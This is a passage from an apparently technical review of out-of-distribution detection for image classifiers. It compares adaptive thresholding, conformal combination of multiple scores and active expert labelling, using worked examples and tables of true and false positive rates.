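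The proven variant avoids the bias but needs far more labels. With 1,000 candidate thresholds, a failure probability of 0.2 and a 5% limit, the proven margin requires about 30,000 OOD labels after training before the first learned score can accept anything. This requirement grows to about 39,000 by the fiftieth deployed score, because the proof divides the allowed failure probability among the scores. A stream of 100,000 inputs with 20% OOD contains only about 20,000 OOD inputs, so the proven variant would never deploy a learned score, while the tested method would attempt almost 50 updates.

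### When the OOD images change

A learned score can fail badly on a new kind of OOD image, because it has learned to separate ID images from the old kind. When Yamada and colleagues switched the OOD images from Places365 to CIFAR-100, ASAT at first exceeded the FPR limit by more than the fixed energy score did. It then adapted quickly, and its TPR was higher than the fixed score's both before and after the switch.

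Specialising a score to the OOD inputs seen so far can make it worse at detecting new ones. Suppose features have two dimensions and ID features follow a standard normal distribution around (0, 0). The old OOD features have the same spread around (3, 0), so the best score for separating the two uses only the first coordinate. New OOD inputs then arrive around (0, 4). The table compares this score with one based on distance from the ID centre, with each threshold set to give a 5% FPR on the old OOD inputs.

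| Score | TPR | FPR on old OOD inputs | FPR on new OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 91% | 5% | 91% |
| Distance from the ID centre | 72% | 5% | 0.5% |

The specialised score has a higher TPR than the distance score until the OOD inputs change, but then it accepts the new ones as readily as ID inputs. The distance score still works after the change because it detects OOD inputs in any direction from the ID data.

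The real violations may also have been larger than reported, because after a change each reported FPR is an average over the last 50,000 inputs. If the true FPR jumps from 4% to 30%, for example, the reported FPR after 5,000 inputs is only 6.6%, because nine tenths of those 50,000 inputs still date from before the change.

ASAT trains and calibrates on only the most recent OOD labels to speed up recovery. As with a fixed score, a smaller window shortens the violation but limits the TPR. More frequent updates also help the score adapt faster, but they require more computation and a wider margin.

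### What more labels cannot fix

ASAT computes its score only from the frozen feature that the classifier extracts from an image. If two different images have the same feature, the new layers cannot separate them, however much labelled data they are trained on.

Suppose that 10% of OOD inputs have features distributed exactly like ID features. Any score computed from the features accepts these inputs at the same rate as ID inputs, so its overall FPR is at least a tenth of its TPR. If the FPR is limited to 5%, the TPR cannot exceed 50%, however many labels the experts provide. Something close to this could happen with Li and colleagues' three-class network, in which the features of cats and dogs overlapped heavily.

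Yamada and colleagues compare ASAT with a reference score they trained offline on ordinary samples of ID and OOD data. ASAT's TPR approached that of the reference, which they describe as confirming optimality. But the reference also has to be learned from data, so its TPR is not an upper limit on what the features allow. A different network or objective might achieve a higher TPR with the same features, and a classifier with better features might raise it further.

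Retraining the earlier layers could recover some of the missing information. It would also change the classifier's labels and every score computed from its features, so the operator would have to recheck accuracy and estimate new thresholds.

### Combining scores without OOD data

A system can also improve its ranking by combining several existing scores. In the two-dimensional example, suppose it uses the first coordinate but also rejects any input farther from the centre than 99% of ID inputs. The FPR on the new OOD inputs falls from 91% to about 13%, and the TPR drops by at most one percentage point.

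Scores on different scales are hard to add, and even adding standardised scores can cancel useful evidence. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* illustrates this with two independent scores that each follow a standard normal distribution for ID images. If OOD images average one point lower on the first score and one point higher on the second, the sum has the same distribution for both groups and cannot separate them, but testing each score separately still can. The table gives the FPR of both approaches at a TPR of 90%.

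| Average OOD scores | Sum of the scores | Separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| −1 and +1 | 90% | 74% |
| −1 and −1 | 45% | 53% |

The sum does better when both scores point the same way, but an operator without OOD images does not know whether they will.

The proposed method converts each score into a conformal p-value, which is low for images that look unfamiliar. It sorts the $K$ p-values from smallest to largest and rejects the image if, for any $i$,

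$$u_{(i)} \leq \frac{i\,\alpha}{K\,(1+\varepsilon)\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K\right)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of ID images that it may reject. The sum in the denominator allows for any dependence between the scores, and $\varepsilon$ allows for the limited number of held-out images. With 11 scores, $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the method rejects an image if a single p-value is at most 0.15%, or if all 11 are at most 1.7%.

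The experiments combined the energy score with Mahalanobis distances and GRAM scores from several layers. The table shows the lowest and highest false positive rates on four out-of-distribution datasets for CIFAR-10 networks, at a true positive rate of 90%.

| Score | ResNet-34 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 9–17% | 7–17% |
| GRAM | 4–8% | 10–20% |
| Energy | 19–27% | 3–58% |
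| Combination | 2–3% | 2–5% |

The combination was far more consistent than any single score. Part of its lead over Mahalanobis distance comes from using earlier layers, which the single Mahalanobis score did not use. The OOD sets were SVHN, LSUN, ImageNet and iSUN, with no near-OOD set such as CIFAR-100, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar objects in photographs of the same style. Adding scores can also make detection worse. On the DenseNet with ImageNet as OOD, adding GRAM to the Mahalanobis and energy scores raised the FPR from 1.9% to 2.8%, because each extra score makes the individual tests stricter.

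Like other conformal guarantees, this one protects only the TPR. But the combined p-values can also serve as a single score. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) lists several established ways to combine them, including the methods of Simes, Fisher and Bonferroni. Simes's method, for instance, gives the score

$$s_{\text{Simes}}(x) = \min_i \frac{K\,u_{(i)}}{i}.$$

An operator could apply the adaptive threshold of Vishwakarma and colleagues to this score. The combination is fixed before deployment, so the labels used to set the threshold could not bias it, and the original FPR guarantee would hold.

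### Choosing which inputs to label

ASAT uses tens of thousands of labels because experts examine every rejected input. In *AHA*, Bai, Zhang and Nowak (2024) instead have experts label only a few hundred inputs from an unlabelled pool of ordinary ID images, corrupted images of known classes and images of new classes.

AHA looks for the point on an existing OOD score where corrupted and new-class images are equally common. The score separates the two least well there, so labels near this point correct many of its mistakes. AHA spends part of the labelling budget finding the point, using a search that tolerates noisy answers. Experts then label equal numbers of images on either side of it, and AHA uses the labels to fine-tune both the classifier and the detector.

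On CIFAR-10, AHA had an average FPR95 of 3.5% over five OOD sets, compared with 19.3% for SCONE, a method that uses the same kind of pool without expert labels. Accuracy on corrupted images rose from 85% to 90%. AHA's FPR95 varied widely between OOD sets and was 0.1% on SVHN but 12% on Places.

*Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) presents a related method that chooses inputs by their gradients. Its results for CIFAR-10, with textures as OOD, show how quickly the benefit of more labels declines.

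| Labels | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 7.5% | 97.5% |
| 1,000 | 4.9% | 98.3% |
| 2,000 | 3.6% | 98.9% |

With 1,000 labels, the FPR95 is just below 5%, so the score could reach a TPR of at least 95% under a 5% limit on the FPR. In both studies, the pool contained the same kind of OOD image as the test, so the results do not show how well the detector would handle a kind that experts had never labelled.

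Neither method keeps the FPR within a chosen limit during deployment. Labels concentrated on difficult inputs are useful for training but distort the estimate of the overall FPR unless the system corrects for how it chose the inputs. An operator could train the score on these labels and set its threshold using a separate random sample of later inputs. This would also avoid the bias that reusing labels causes in ASAT.
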